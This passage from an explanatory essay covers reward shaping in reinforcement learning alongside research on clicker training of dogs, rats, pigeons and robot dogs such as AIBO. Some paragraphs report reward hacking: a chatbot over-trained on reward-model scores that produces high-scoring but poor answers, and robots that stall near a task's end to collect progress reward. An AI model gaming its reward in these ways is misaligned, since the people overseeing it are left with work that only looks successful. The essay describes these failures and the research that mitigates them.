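where a is the action taken and max picks the best action a' in the next state. The second learner has no shaping terms in its rule, but its stored values already include Φ(s') and Φ(s), so its error comes out the same. After the same experiences, the two tables still differ by exactly Φ(s). Most learners choose by comparing the actions open to them in one state, and there the difference cancels, so both make the same choices with the same probabilities.

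The extra reward therefore works like a set of starting estimates of value, which guide the learner until experience overrides them. Wiewiora warns that if these values start too low, the time the learner needs to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the size of the task. Values that start too high can avoid this in a predictable world, because each action the learner tries turns out worse than estimated, so it moves on to another.

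Ng's theorem guarantees only that the extra reward won't change which behavior is best, and the gain in learning speed can be small. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that the potential form sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping. Its main advantage was that the results depended much less on the size of the extra reward.

### The task reward behind the theorem

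The theorem compares training on R + F with training on R, and it holds whether or not R describes what anyone wanted. That guarantee may be all the designer needs for a game with a score or a robot with a charger. An animal trainer has no such R for the theorem to preserve, because the food is the only reward that depends on the trick. Knox and Stone leave the task reward out of TAMER for a similar reason, since they want the trainer alone to decide what counts as good behaviour.

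Animal trainers face the same problem as with the bicycle. A dog that earns cheese for stepping towards a cupboard could step back and earn it again. A designer following Ng would subtract reward when the dog stepped back, but a trainer cannot take back cheese that the dog has eaten. Trainers instead keep raising the standard, so the first step soon earns nothing. This requires someone to watch and judge the dog, whereas Ng's method needs a formula that can score every state in advance. With the formula, though, the learner does not have to unlearn earlier behaviour, as it does when the standard rises.

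People who rate a chatbot's answers are closer to the trainer's position. Developers usually use their ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot on those predictions. Bahrpeyma places this in a separate class, reward replacement, because the predicted rating replaces a task reward that nobody has written down. Asking whether the best policy has stayed the same makes sense only if someone can state how the predicted rating relates to that task reward.

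### Progress scores for robots

Roboticists still use the theorem much as Ng and colleagues intended. A robot that plugs in a cable or folds a shirt often gets only a yes-or-no reward at the end, so recent projects add a model that estimates its progress. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds a potential to the yes-or-no reward on real robots. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to build the progress estimate and repeats the 1999 proof to justify adding it.

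*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates a robot's progress on a task from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper shows that when future rewards are discounted, a reward equal to the increase in progress in effect rewards the robot for time spent in advanced states. The robot may then get more reward by stopping near the end than by risking a final move that could undo its work.

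The potential form removes this incentive by penalizing delay. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stands still at 0.9 receives 0 per step from the plain difference, but 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 from the potential form. If it waits forever, these penalties add up to 0.9 after discounting, which cancels the reward for reaching 0.9. On three real tasks, the full system succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without the potential form, the success rate fell to 41.3% because the robots reached a good enough state and stayed there.

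In simulation, shaping hardly changed the final success rate, which was 81.0% with shaping and 79.9% with the yes-or-no reward alone. But robots trained with shaping needed 395 attempts instead of 560 to get most of the way there. This is roughly what one would expect from the theorem. A weakness of the set-up is that the model that supplies the potential also determines when the task is done, by checking whether progress has reached 0.95. In a separate test, it classified 92.8% of 180 recorded attempts correctly. The theorem's guarantee applies to success as the model measures it, even when that measurement is wrong.

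Other reward designs lack the guarantee. *DenseReward* (2026) adds a weighted progress score after every five actions. A robot that stays at a score of 0.9 is rewarded for that score again each time. The weighting limits the total, but the formula doesn't penalise the delay. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) covers rewards that language models write as computer code, and states that these carry no guarantee. A bonus at every step can favour longer runs. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents that build-up, but can still change which route the agent prefers.

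### What "reward shaping" means for language models

The term "reward shaping" has again become looser in the training of language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) survey work that uses extra rewards for length, format, style, grammar and progress through the steps of a problem. They describe shaping as guidance that does not substantially change the best policy, but several of these rewards are meant to change it. If two answers are both correct, a reward for correctness alone scores them equally, but adding a penalty for length favors the shorter one. The penalty is therefore part of the goal, and the designer has to justify it as such. Yang and colleagues also warn that each added term gives the model something new to exploit.

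A few methods keep the original form. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a running estimate of an answer's length as the basis for a potential, which gives the model feedback on length word by word without making short answers better in themselves. In *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, the potential at a given point is the reward a trial answer would earn there, and the model receives the change in potential between two points. But TACO's training method rescales rewards across groups of whole attempts, so the theorem no longer applies exactly. The paper offers the theorem as an argument that the design is sound rather than as a guarantee.

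These potentials often come from models that are still learning, and the sources seem to disagree about whether this matters. *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential because the standard proof does not directly cover one that changes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps improving its potential throughout training, relying on a 2012 proof by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee still holds. For it to hold, the terms in the telescoping sum must cancel, so the amount added when the agent enters a state must equal the amount subtracted when it leaves. If the program updates the potential in between and subtracts the new value, the terms no longer cancel.

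*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shares little with Ng's work beyond the term "reward shaping". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on a reward model's scores. If training pushes those scores too far, the chatbot can end up giving high-scoring answers that read badly, a case of reward hacking. Fu and colleagues transform the existing score rather than adding a second reward. They subtract the score of a reference answer from the score of the new one, then pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An answer 1 point better than the reference gets a reward of 0.73, and one 5 points better gets 0.993. Going from 5 points to 9 adds less than 0.007, so the chatbot gains almost nothing from extreme scores.

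Applying the sigmoid can reverse the order of two policies, which potential-based reward never does. Suppose one chatbot always beats the reference by 2 points, while another ties with it half the time and beats it by 5 the other half. The second has the higher average on the raw scores, 2.5 against 2, but after the sigmoid the first is ahead, 0.88 to 0.75. This suits Fu and colleagues, who distrust the reward model's highest scores and want them to have less influence. Ng and colleagues assumed the task reward was correct, so they wanted the policy that maximizes it to stay the same.

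In the main experiment, training a small model on the raw scores made it much worse. Another language model, acting as judge and allowing for length, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 0.1% of the time. With the sigmoid, it preferred them 70.8% of the time. Rescaling each score by the lowest and highest seen so far did nearly as well, at 67.0%, so the exact curve may matter less than having a firm limit. Clipping scores to a band around their running average failed completely, perhaps because the band rises along with the scores. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version of a model reached during training. It mainly kept the model from getting worse afterwards, and one of the four models they tested showed no clear collapse even without it.

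## What the click does and whether it helps

The formulas for extra reward assume that the reward reaches the learner on the step that earned it. A trainer with a biscuit is usually a few seconds late, and that delay matters a great deal to an animal. In 1948 the psychologist G. Robert Grice taught rats to choose between black and white. *How clicker training works* (Feng, Howell and Bennett, 2016) reports that rats fed immediately learned the task in a median of 20 trials, while rats fed five seconds late took 580. For rats that also waited five seconds but got an immediate signal that food was coming, the median was 155. The signal eliminated about three quarters of the extra trials caused by the delay.

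Trainers expect a clicker to do the same for a dog. Psychologists have proposed three explanations of how such a signal works and have tested them mainly on rats and pigeons. The evidence on whether a clicker improves ordinary training is much weaker.

### Reward, marker or bridge

Trainers call the click a secondary reinforcer, an event marker or a bridging stimulus, often interchangeably. Feng and colleagues point out that each name implies a different mechanism, which leads to different predictions.

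Skinner explained the click as a conditioned reinforcer. If so, the click should be enough to train a new act without any food, and to keep an old act going for a while after the food stops. A sound that has never come before food should do neither.

Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas proposed the marking hypothesis in 1979. It holds that a sudden event, or marker, makes an animal search its memory for a possible cause. The act just before the marker then stands out, so the animal can still connect it with food that arrives later. The marker doesn't need to have been paired with food before. It should help even when it follows wrong choices as well as right ones, because it only makes each choice easier to remember.

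Kaplan and Hearst suggested in 1982 that the signal acts as a bridge. Two events seem to belong together if something fills the time between them, so a signal that lasts for the whole delay should work better than a short one. A clicker would make a poor bridge because its sound is very short.

More than one of these mechanisms could operate at once, so experimenters have had to design tasks in which only one could help.

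### Experiments that separate the three

The direct test of whether a signal reinforces behavior is to offer it without food. Skinner did this with the four rats described earlier, which had heard the sound paired with food 60 times. They pressed the lever often at first, which a neutral sound would not explain. Egger and Miller later paired a signal with food 135 times for their rats. The rats then pressed a lever more when this signal came before the food than when an unfamiliar tone did.

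To test marking, an experimenter has to give the signal after every choice, right or wrong. Even if the signal is rewarding, it rewards both choices equally and can't teach the animal which one is correct. Edgar's thesis on the marking effect describes how Lieberman's group did this in a T-shaped maze. As soon as a rat had chosen an arm, the experimenter picked it up and put it back in the choice box or its home cage for 60 seconds. The rat then went to the start box, where it got food if it had chosen correctly. Rats handled this way learned the maze despite the delay. In 1983, Thomas and colleagues used a similar maze and marked the moment of choice with a sound, a light or handling. The marked rats needed fewer trials to learn than unmarked ones.

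*Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement* (Williams, 1991) compared all three mechanisms in the same animals. Four rats had to press the left lever when a light came on and the right lever when they heard a noise. Once a rat had made ten correct choices in a row, it had to learn the opposite rule. Food followed a correct choice after 3, 6 or 12 seconds. The conditions differed only in when a tone sounded during that wait. The last column gives the number of trials the rats needed as a proportion of the number needed with no tone.

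| When the tone sounded | What it tests | Trials needed (no tone = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| For the whole delay, after correct choices only | Reinforcement | 0.31 |
| Briefly, after correct choices only | Reinforcement by a short signal | 0.41 |
| For the whole delay, after every choice | Bridging | 1.05 |
| Briefly, after every choice | Marking | 0.98 |

A tone that came only before food cut the work by more than half, but a tone after every choice made no difference. The experiment was small and one rat died before it ended, but the pattern was consistent across the animals.

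The experiment is strong evidence for reinforcement but weaker evidence against marking. As Williams notes, the rats had already learned that the tone meant food, so hearing it after a wrong choice probably rewarded the mistake and could have hidden some benefit from marking. The levers also withdrew and the light or noise stopped after every choice. These events may have marked the choice so well that a tone could add nothing.

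The best evidence for bridging came from Rescorla's experiments with pigeons in 1982. In the most important one, each of two lights was followed by food on half of its trials and by a second signal on half. For one light, the signal and the food came on the same trials, so the signal filled the gap between the light and the food, while for the other they came on different trials. The pigeons responded more to the first light, even though the signal and the food had followed both lights equally often.

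Later researchers found another explanation. The pigeons also responded more to the signal itself when it followed the first light. They had apparently learned that the signal meant food after one light but not the other, so it could act as a reward in only one case. Rescorla also found that a longer sound before food worked better than a shorter one. Feng and colleagues reply that a longer sound might be a stronger reward, and add that nobody had specifically examined this. But Astley and Perkins had already reported evidence for it in *Stimulus duration and conditioned reinforcing value measured by a learning-tests procedure* (1985). In their pigeons, signals of 10 and 30 seconds rewarded a choice, but signals of 3 seconds did not.

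That result may not count against the clicker, whose sound lasts a fraction of a second, because Williams's rats learned well from a tone of half a second to a second. All the rats had first heard the tone continue until the food arrived, and Williams suspects that they would have learned less well from a short tone without this experience. A trainer who delivers food right after the click in the first lessons gives a dog a similar experience.

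Another pigeon experiment shows how much the signal's closeness to food matters. *Function matters* describes how Cronin (1980) made pigeons wait a minute for food after a correct choice. One colour of light appeared immediately after the choice, and a different colour appeared just before the food. After a wrong choice, the colours appeared in the reverse order and no food came. So a wrong choice immediately produced the colour that usually came just before food. The birds began to make more wrong choices, which shouldn't have happened if the lights had only marked the choices.

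The evidence is therefore best for reinforcement. Marking seems to occur in some circumstances, but a clicker is an unlikely marker in the laboratory sense. Marking is supposed to depend on a surprising event that does not predict food, whereas trainers use a familiar sound that reliably comes before food. *Function matters* also suggests that the click works as a cue to go and collect the food. If a dog runs to its trainer at the sound, it eats sooner and has less time to do something else that the food might reward by accident.

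### Clicks that no food follows

In Skinner's experiment, the sound quickly lost its reinforcing effect under extinction, and the four rats almost stopped pressing within 30 to 50 trials. McCall and Burgin (2002) found the same with horses that pushed a flap to hear a buzzer previously paired with grain. These horses pushed more often than horses that heard a neutral sound in the first half-hour, but the two groups pushed equally often in the second.

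Trainers disagree about whether food should follow every click. According to *Function matters*, dog trainers commonly advise giving food even after a mistaken click, but zoo trainers often give only the click after some correct acts. *Partial rewarding during clicker training does not improve naïve dogs' learning speed* (Cimarelli, Schoesswender and colleagues, 2020) tested the zoo trainers' practice on dogs with no previous clicker training. According to *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks*, some dogs were rewarded 60% of the time and others every time, and both groups learned equally fast.

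But the dogs that sometimes went without food behaved more pessimistically afterwards. In a typical test for pessimism, a dog learns that a bowl in one place holds food and a bowl in another is empty. The experimenter then puts a bowl between the two places and times how long the dog takes to approach it. A slow approach suggests that the dog expects an empty bowl. The trial gives a trainer little reason to give food less often, at least with a beginner.

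### The clicker against food alone

None of this shows that a dog learns faster with a clicker than with food alone. In 2016 Feng and colleagues found only five studies that made this comparison in companion or farm animals. All five paired the signal with food or water before training began.

| Animals and task | Signal | Result compared with food or water alone |
|---|---|---|
| 48 horses pressing a lever (2002) | Buzzer | No difference in learning |
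| Horses touching a traffic cone (2004) | Clicker | No difference in learning |
| Dwarf goats choosing a shape on a screen (2007) | Tone | Faster learning |
| Pet dogs touching a traffic cone (2008) | Clicker | No difference in learning |
| Dogs lying down and staying (unpublished thesis) | Clicker-type signal | Less progress, but no statistical test |

Only the goats learned faster, but *Function matters* points out that the goats in the signal group also heard a different tone after each mistake. The other goats got no signal after mistakes, so the error tone could explain the benefit.

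Smith and Davis (2008) did find one difference when they trained pet dogs in their own homes. After the food stopped, the clicker-trained dogs kept touching the cone for longer. However, these dogs still heard a click for every touch, while the other dogs got nothing. The click may have acted as a reward, or the dogs may have taken longer to notice that anything had changed.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the animals may not have learned the signal well enough. Where the studies reported the number of pairings, it was only 20, and the animals were not kept hungry. Skinner used 50 to 200 pairings to be sure of the effect. But he found that a hungry rat could learn what the sound meant from a single pairing, and Pryor tells trainers that two or three are enough.

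Later studies produced similar results. Chiandetti and colleagues (2016) taught 51 dogs to open a bread box using food alone, food with a click, or food with the word "bravo", and found no difference between the three methods. Dorey, Blandina and Udell (2020) taught shelter puppies to stay and to wave. Puppies trained with food alone made more progress on the stay task than those trained with a clicker, but there was no difference on the wave task.

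### Three experiments with shelter puppies

Gilchrist and colleagues ran the most careful comparisons. The previous trials had used animals of different ages and histories, so they chose puppies 8 to 22 weeks old that were unlikely to have had any training. They assigned each puppy at random to food alone, a click and food, or the made-up word "chee" and food. Puppies in the two signal groups first heard the signal paired with food 20 times. The others got 20 pieces of food without a signal, and the trainer thought "chee" before each one to keep the timing similar.

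In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer under the rising standard described earlier. Those trained with food alone reached longer sits than those that heard "chee". The gap between the group averages was fairly large, at 0.76 standard deviations, or about three quarters of the typical spread among puppies. The clicker group fell between the other two and did not differ reliably from either.

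The second experiment tested the claim that a clicker helps at a distance. The 75 puppies were trained in 17 steps to touch a cone with their noses, first beside the trainer and eventually with the trainer nearly six metres away. The clicker group completed about one step more on average than the "chee" group, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. Many puppies dropped out before distance became part of the task, leaving too few to analyse that part separately.

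The third experiment tested precision. Ninety puppies were presented with a row of five blue and yellow blocks. At first, touching any block earned food, then only certain blocks did, and at the hardest levels only one did. A puppy had to touch a correct block four times in a row to move up a level. The three groups again progressed about equally.

These experiments were large enough to detect only medium or large effects. In the third, the estimated difference between the clicker and food alone was 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of nearly 0.6 in either direction. The clicker could therefore still modestly help or hinder training. A very large benefit, like the one Grice's signal produced in rats, is unlikely in this setting.

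### Clicker or voice

Other trials compared a click with a spoken word. Thorn and colleagues (2006) taught twelve shelter dogs to sit. The dogs that heard a click and those that heard "good dog" learned about equally fast on the first day, but the clicker dogs were slower to sit when training resumed two days later.

Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities*, got a more favourable result with 20 miniature piglets. They taught the piglets to fetch objects in ten steps, using either a click or the words "very good", followed one second later by a piece of biscuit. The piglets trained with the clicker needed fewer repetitions, mainly on the harder steps, such as picking up the object and turning with it. But when the piglets later had to choose a previously rewarded object over a new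 one, those trained by voice chose correctly more often.

The piglets had heard people talking since soon after birth, and "very good" takes longer to say than a click takes to sound, so the voice may have been a weak signal for them. There was also no group trained with food alone. The study therefore supports the choice of a click over those two words, but doesn't show that either signal is better than none. (The paper also says that Grice's rats learned in about 20 trials with a signal. That is the figure for immediate food.)

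### What the meta-analysis measured

Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of conditioned reinforcers in animal training, and their summary result seems much more encouraging. They combined six of the studies, covering 23 dogs, horses and goats, and found a medium effect, with a Tau-U of 0.77 and a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89.

In its simplest form, Tau-U compares every score from before training with every score from during training. It is the share of pairs in which the animal did better during training, minus the share in which it did worse. If there are no ties, a Tau-U of 0.77 means the animal did better during training in about 88.5% of pairs.

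The comparison was with a period of no training, so the Tau-U shows only that animals learn when trained with a click and food. Training dogs with food alone would also work much better than no training, and might give the same Tau-U. The result is therefore compatible with the trials that found no benefit from the clicker.

### When the food is late

Defenders of the clicker can reply that these trials tested it where it was least needed. If the trainer stands beside the animal and feeds it straight away, there is hardly any delay for a signal to fill. *Function matters* makes this point and notes that trainers often choose a clicker because they can't deliver food at once. The reply is hard to check against the published research because 20 of the 34 studies that Pfaller-Sadovsky and colleagues reviewed did not clearly state how long the animal waited between the signal and the reward.

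Gilchrist and colleagues found that food arrived, on average, 1.2 to 4 seconds after the correct act, depending on the group. In the sitting experiment, the puppies trained with food alone waited 3.1 seconds and still did best. If three seconds without a signal hurt a puppy's learning nearly as much as five seconds hurt that of Grice's rats, those puppies should have struggled.

A likely explanation is that the animals trained with food alone did have a signal. A puppy can see the trainer's hand move towards the treat bag, and soon learns what that means. *Function matters* suggests that this happened in one of the horse trials, where the click may have added little to the sight of the food and the trainer's movements. If so, the trials compare the clicker with whatever other signal the animal has noticed.

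If so, a clicker should help most when those natural signals come at the wrong moment or draw the animal's attention to the wrong place. A trial at Auburn University, *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs* (2025), fits this prediction. It used 28 young Labradors bred for detection work, half trained with a clicker and a ball and half with the ball alone. The dogs had to search a row of boxes for a target smell, then sit facing the right one. In the final stage they worked off the leash, with the trainer about two and a half metres from the boxes, and had to take that position within three seconds of sniffing the box and hold it for two more.

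The two groups did equally well until that final stage, where the clicker dogs needed 36 trials on average and the ball-only dogs needed 68. Five of the ball-only dogs, and none of the clicker dogs, used up all their sessions in this stage without meeting the standard. The ball arrived after a little more than three seconds in both groups, but the clicker dogs heard the click after about one second.

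In a later test both groups found the smell about equally often. The difference was in how they showed where it was:

| | Clicker and ball | Ball alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found the target | 94% | 98% |
| Faced the box | 92% | 69% |
| Distance from the box | 43 cm | 53 cm |

The behaviour of the ball-only dogs suggests why. While waiting for the throw, they tended to look up or back at the trainer, or step backwards to catch the ball. The ball then rewarded whatever they were doing when it arrived, and one dog learned to lift a paw.

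This is the best evidence so far that a clicker can speed up training, but it comes from one small trial. One trainer delivered all the rewards and knew which dogs were in which group. The final stage was also one of five at which the researchers compared the groups, which made a chance difference more likely. After the standard correction for five comparisons, the p-value would be 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial needs repeating with other trainers and ordinary pets. For now, a clicker seems worth the trouble when the exact position matters and the trainer has to stand back, but it is probably optional for teaching a dog to sit when the trainer is close by.

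### How a program learns its own clicks

Temporal-difference learning, the method that Barto and Sutton developed with animal learning in mind, gives an exact form to the idea that a predictor of reward acts as a reward. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s. After every step it checks the estimate for the state it has just left against what it found next. The difference is the prediction error:

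δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The program then moves V(s) part of the way towards r + γV(s'), where r is the reward for the step and s' is the new state. It uses its estimate for the new state in place of the rewards still to come, so it doesn't have to wait until the end of the task.

A simulated dog passes through three states in a row. It sits, hears a click, and waits while the trainer reaches for the food. The food is worth 10, nothing else carries any reward, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate halfway to its target. All the estimates start at 0. The table shows them during training and then during three more runs in which the click comes but the food does not.

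| After | Sitting | Click | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run with food | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 runs with food | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 runs with food | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many runs with food | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 run without food | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 runs without food | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 runs without food | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

In the first run, only the wait gains value, because it comes directly before the food. In the second, the click gains value because it leads to the wait. In the third, sitting gains value too. The step from sitting to the click carries no reward, so the whole increase comes from the value the click has acquired, which makes the click a conditioned reinforcer.

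The click could also teach something new. Suppose the fully trained program spins round for the first time, an act it had valued at 0, and hears the click. The prediction error is 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1, so the program learns that spinning is worthwhile, as Skinner's rats learned to press a lever for a sound. The last three rows show the other half of that experiment. After three runs without food, the click has lost half its value, but sitting has lost only about an eighth. The program keeps sitting for a while without food and then sits less, because nothing restores the click's value.

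The same arithmetic explains the main result in Williams's experiment, at least for a program with no memory beyond its current state. Suppose the program chooses correctly half the time, and a correct choice leads to food worth 10 after a wait. Without a tone, the wait is the same state after either choice, so its value settles around 5. Both choices are valued at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the program can't learn which is right. A tone after every choice doesn't help, because the wait with the tone is also worth 5 on average. If the tone comes only after correct choices, the wait with the tone is worth 10 and the silent wait is worth 0, so the correct choice is worth 9 and the wrong one 0.

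Real rats learned without a tone, only more slowly, so they must have remembered something of what they had done. A simple program of this kind also can't reproduce the effect of marking, because a sound that carries no information about reward changes none of its choices, no matter how much it would startle a rat.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Recordings from animals' brains suggest that something like the prediction error exists there too. Researchers have long linked reward with dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. According to the leading hypothesis, which Feng and colleagues credit to Wolfram Schultz, dopamine changes when a reward differs from what the animal expected. The simulated dog shows what this change would look like if the click came without warning, from a state worth 0.

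| | Prediction error at the click | Prediction error when food is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | +10 |
| After training, food arrives | +8.1 | 0 |
| After training, no food | +8.1 | −10 |

In the recordings that Feng and colleagues describe, dopamine rises when an animal receives a signal it has learned predicts a reward, and does not rise again when the reward arrives. If the reward fails to come, dopamine activity falls below its normal level when the reward was due. That drop may help explain why animals so quickly give up an act that earns only a click.

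The match supports the view that a click acts as a conditioned reinforcer. But it doesn't show that a dog enjoys the click. Feng and colleagues write that the signal takes over the pleasurable effects of the reward, yet they cite evidence that dopamine plays no part in the experience of pleasure. Dopamine also rises briefly after many kinds of stimulus, before the brain has determined whether a reward will follow. Feng and colleagues suggest that this early response might contribute to marking, although nobody had tested the idea.

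### Signals the learner finds and signals the trainer gives

In temporal-difference learning, any state that regularly comes before reward gains value and so serves as a click, whether or not the designer intended it. In the nine-square example, the squares next to the charger come to serve as clicks for the squares further away. The program learns these values from the reward alone and updates them as the reward changes.

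Animals do much the same, which is why a dog trained with food alone watches the trainer's hands. But the signals an animal finds for itself may come too late or be in the wrong place. The Auburn dogs that looked round for the ball had correctly learned where it came from, but looking round interfered with the task. A clicker gives the dog a signal that is easy to recognise, works at a distance, and doesn't require it to turn its head.

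The trainer also decides when to click, and can mark one sit among twenty because it was straighter than the rest, a second after it happened and before any food has appeared. The dog gets the trainer's judgement of that particular sit, including any mistake in the judgement or its timing. A value in the program only summarises the rewards that have followed a state so far. A program that learns only from its own predictions can't receive a trainer's judgement unless someone builds in a way to do it.

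## Robots and virtual dogs trained with a click

In the early 2000s, two research groups deliberately copied the methods of clicker trainers. A Sony laboratory in Paris used them on a robot dog, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used them on an animated one.

### Sony's robot dog and the Budapest ethologists

AIBO was a four-legged robot that Sony sold as a pet. It had many ready-made behaviours, such as kicking a ball, and switched between them according to its programmed drives and its surroundings. Some, including dances and gymnastic moves, hardly ever appeared. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, at Sony's Paris laboratory, wanted owners to be able to call up such a move with a word. They thought this was much like the problem an animal trainer faces.

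Ádám Miklósi studied dogs and tamed wolves at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest. According to *What Do Dogs Think of Robot Dogs?* (Kenneally, 2003), he and his graduate student Enikő Kubinyi contacted Kaplan after Miklósi came across AIBO. They hoped to learn from real dogs how to program the robot better, and to use the robot to find out what makes a dog recognise another dog.

The four published their method in *Robotic clicker training* (Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2002). *Training of autonomous robots* (Kaplan and Oudeyer, 2004), a patent first filed in April 2001, sets out the full procedure.

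### How AIBO learned to dig on command

The procedure relies on a map that links each of the robot's behaviours to those that may come next, with a probability for each link. A standing AIBO might walk, kick or sit, and from sitting it might push with its front legs or wave. Kaplan and Oudeyer also considered describing each behaviour by features such as its starting position and purpose, and having the program calculate which behaviours were similar. That was quicker to set up, but it made the robot's next move harder to predict.

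AIBO's trainer has two signals. The robot's programmers build in the primary reinforcer, which is a pat on the head or the word "Bravo". The secondary, or conditioned, reinforcer is the word "good" or anything else the robot can detect. To teach it, the trainer says "good" and then "Bravo", preferably more than 30 times, until the program registers that "good" regularly comes before "Bravo". AIBO then flashes its eyes, moves its tail or makes a happy sound.

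In the patent's main example, the trainer wants AIBO to sit and scratch the ground with its left front paw.

| What AIBO does | What the trainer says | What AIBO does next |
|---|---|---|
| Walks | Nothing | Tries something else |
| Raises its left front leg to kick | Nothing | Tries something else |
| Sits | "Good" | Explores behaviours linked to sitting |
| Pushes with both front legs | Nothing | Tries something else |
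| Lifts its left front paw as if to wave hello | "Good" | Explores other movements of that leg |
| Digs, after several other attempts | "Bravo" | Stores the sequence and waits for a command word |

When the trainer says "good", the robot changes where it searches. When the trainer says "bravo", the search ends and the program stores the final behaviour along with those that earned a "good". The trainer then says the command word, such as "dig". AIBO blinks to show that it has heard a new word and waits for the trainer to repeat it. If the second word doesn't match the first, the robot hangs its head.

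The program still can't determine whether "dig" refers to the whole sequence or only to the last step, so AIBO performs sit, hello and dig in order. If the trainer says "Bravo", the command covers all three steps, even if the trainer wanted only the digging. Otherwise AIBO tries a shorter sequence, and it may end up with digging alone.

### What "good" adds when praise is instant

With a live dog, the click bridges the seconds before the food arrives. AIBO has no such delay, because "Bravo" takes no longer to say than "good" and the program can react to either at once. The 30 pairings are also optional, since Kaplan and Oudeyer describe a simpler method where the owner presses the robot's left front foot twice and the next signal becomes the secondary reinforcer.

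"Good" is useful because it lets the trainer keep the program searching from what it has just done, whereas "Bravo" makes the program store it. If the trainer said "Bravo" when AIBO sat down, the program would store sitting and wait for a command word.

Praising each correct step can save a robot many attempts. Suppose every behaviour leads to five others with equal probability, and digging is three steps from standing. A robot that tries three-step routes at random will need 125 attempts on average to find the right one. If the trainer says "good" after each correct step, and the robot keeps trying from the last behaviour that earned praise, each step takes five tries on average, or fifteen in all.

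This differs from what a click does for a dog, and it doesn't quite match any of the three accounts Feng and colleagues compared. In the basic version, the probabilities on the map never change, so saying "good" after AIBO sits doesn't make it sit more often in future. By Skinner's definition, then, the word isn't a reinforcer. Kaplan and Oudeyer also describe a version in which "good" raises the probability of the transition that earned it. They found this version more interesting but harder to build.

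The trainer can also say "Good" many times before a single "Bravo" without weakening its effect, whereas a click loses its power over an animal once food stops following it. The robot's designers kept the trainer's two signals but left out extinction, which is one of the main reasons trainers use them so carefully.

### Luring, moving the limbs and waiting

Kaplan and Oudeyer chose clicker training after comparing it with other ways to teach a dog. Their ratings were as follows:

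| Technique | Can teach sequences | Can teach unusual actions | Use with animals | Use with autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the limbs by hand | No | With difficulty | Seldom used | Difficult |
| Luring with food or a toy | With difficulty | With difficulty | Good for simple actions | Seldom used |
| Waiting for the act and rewarding it | No | No | Good | Good |
| Imitation | Yes | Yes | Seldom used | Difficult |
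| Shaping, including clicker training | Yes | Yes | Very good | Not used yet |

A dog stays passive and learns poorly when its owner teaches it to sit by pushing its rear to the floor while repeating "sit." Factories have long taught positions to robot arms by guiding them by hand, but AIBO is always moving. A program could treat pressure on AIBO's back as a request to sit, but it is hard to see how pushing could teach it a dance.

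In luring, the trainer leads the dog into position with a treat held in front of its nose. AIBO had a built-in interest in red objects, and some owners used one to lead it around. This method could bring AIBO to a place, but it couldn't pick out one of the robot's rare moves.

Kaplan and Oudeyer tested the third method on a simple prototype. The robot performed behaviours at random, and the trainer said "sit" whenever it happened to sit. When there were many behaviours to name, the trainer had to wait too long for each one.

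The last entry in the table was already wrong when the patent was filed. Saksida and colleagues had shaped a mobile robot with rewards in 1997, and their robot was closer to a real dog than AIBO was in one respect, because rewards changed its movements. AIBO already had a complete digging movement in its memory, and training only located it and gave it a name. A dog that learns to spin from clicks for small turns of the head gradually builds a movement it didn't perform before.

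The patent describes one use that comes closer to raising the standard as training goes on. To teach AIBO the name of an object, the trainer says "good" as the robot points its camera more and more directly at the object, then says "Bravo" and the name once the robot is looking straight at it. Skinner's dog learned to approach a cupboard in much the same way.

### The animated dog at MIT

Bruce Blumberg's group at MIT wanted animated characters that could learn while a person interacted with them. The group got help from Gary Wilkes, the dog trainer who had held the first clicker seminar with Karen Pryor. In *Clicker Training, MIT and Scientific American Frontiers*, Wilkes recalls that Blumberg phoned to ask for his help with "virtual dog training". A television programme later showed the training of real and virtual dogs together.

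*Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters* (Blumberg, 2002) combined reinforcement learning with ideas from animal training. The program learns which action brings a good outcome after which cue. Suppose a trainer rewards a virtual dog for lying down until it does so often. The trainer then starts saying "down" as the dog begins the movement, and rewards it only when the word was said. The word now predicts whether lying down will be rewarded, so the program links the word to the action.

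The program credits a reward to the action that led to it, rather than to the dog's pose when the reward arrives. A trainer may care which movement the dog used to reach a pose. For example, a dog can end up lying down by rolling or by simply dropping to the floor, and a trainer teaching it to roll would want to reward only the roll.

This is especially useful with luring, in which the dog moves through a series of poses as it follows the trainer's lure. If the series is new and earns a reward, the program can save it as a new action that the dog can later perform without the lure. The animated dog could learn movements that nobody had stored as complete actions, which AIBO could not do.

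AIBO was better than Blumberg's virtual dog at learning sequences of several actions. Blumberg's paper lists this among the things its system could not yet do, although Knox and Stone credit the dog with it.

### How well the two dogs learned

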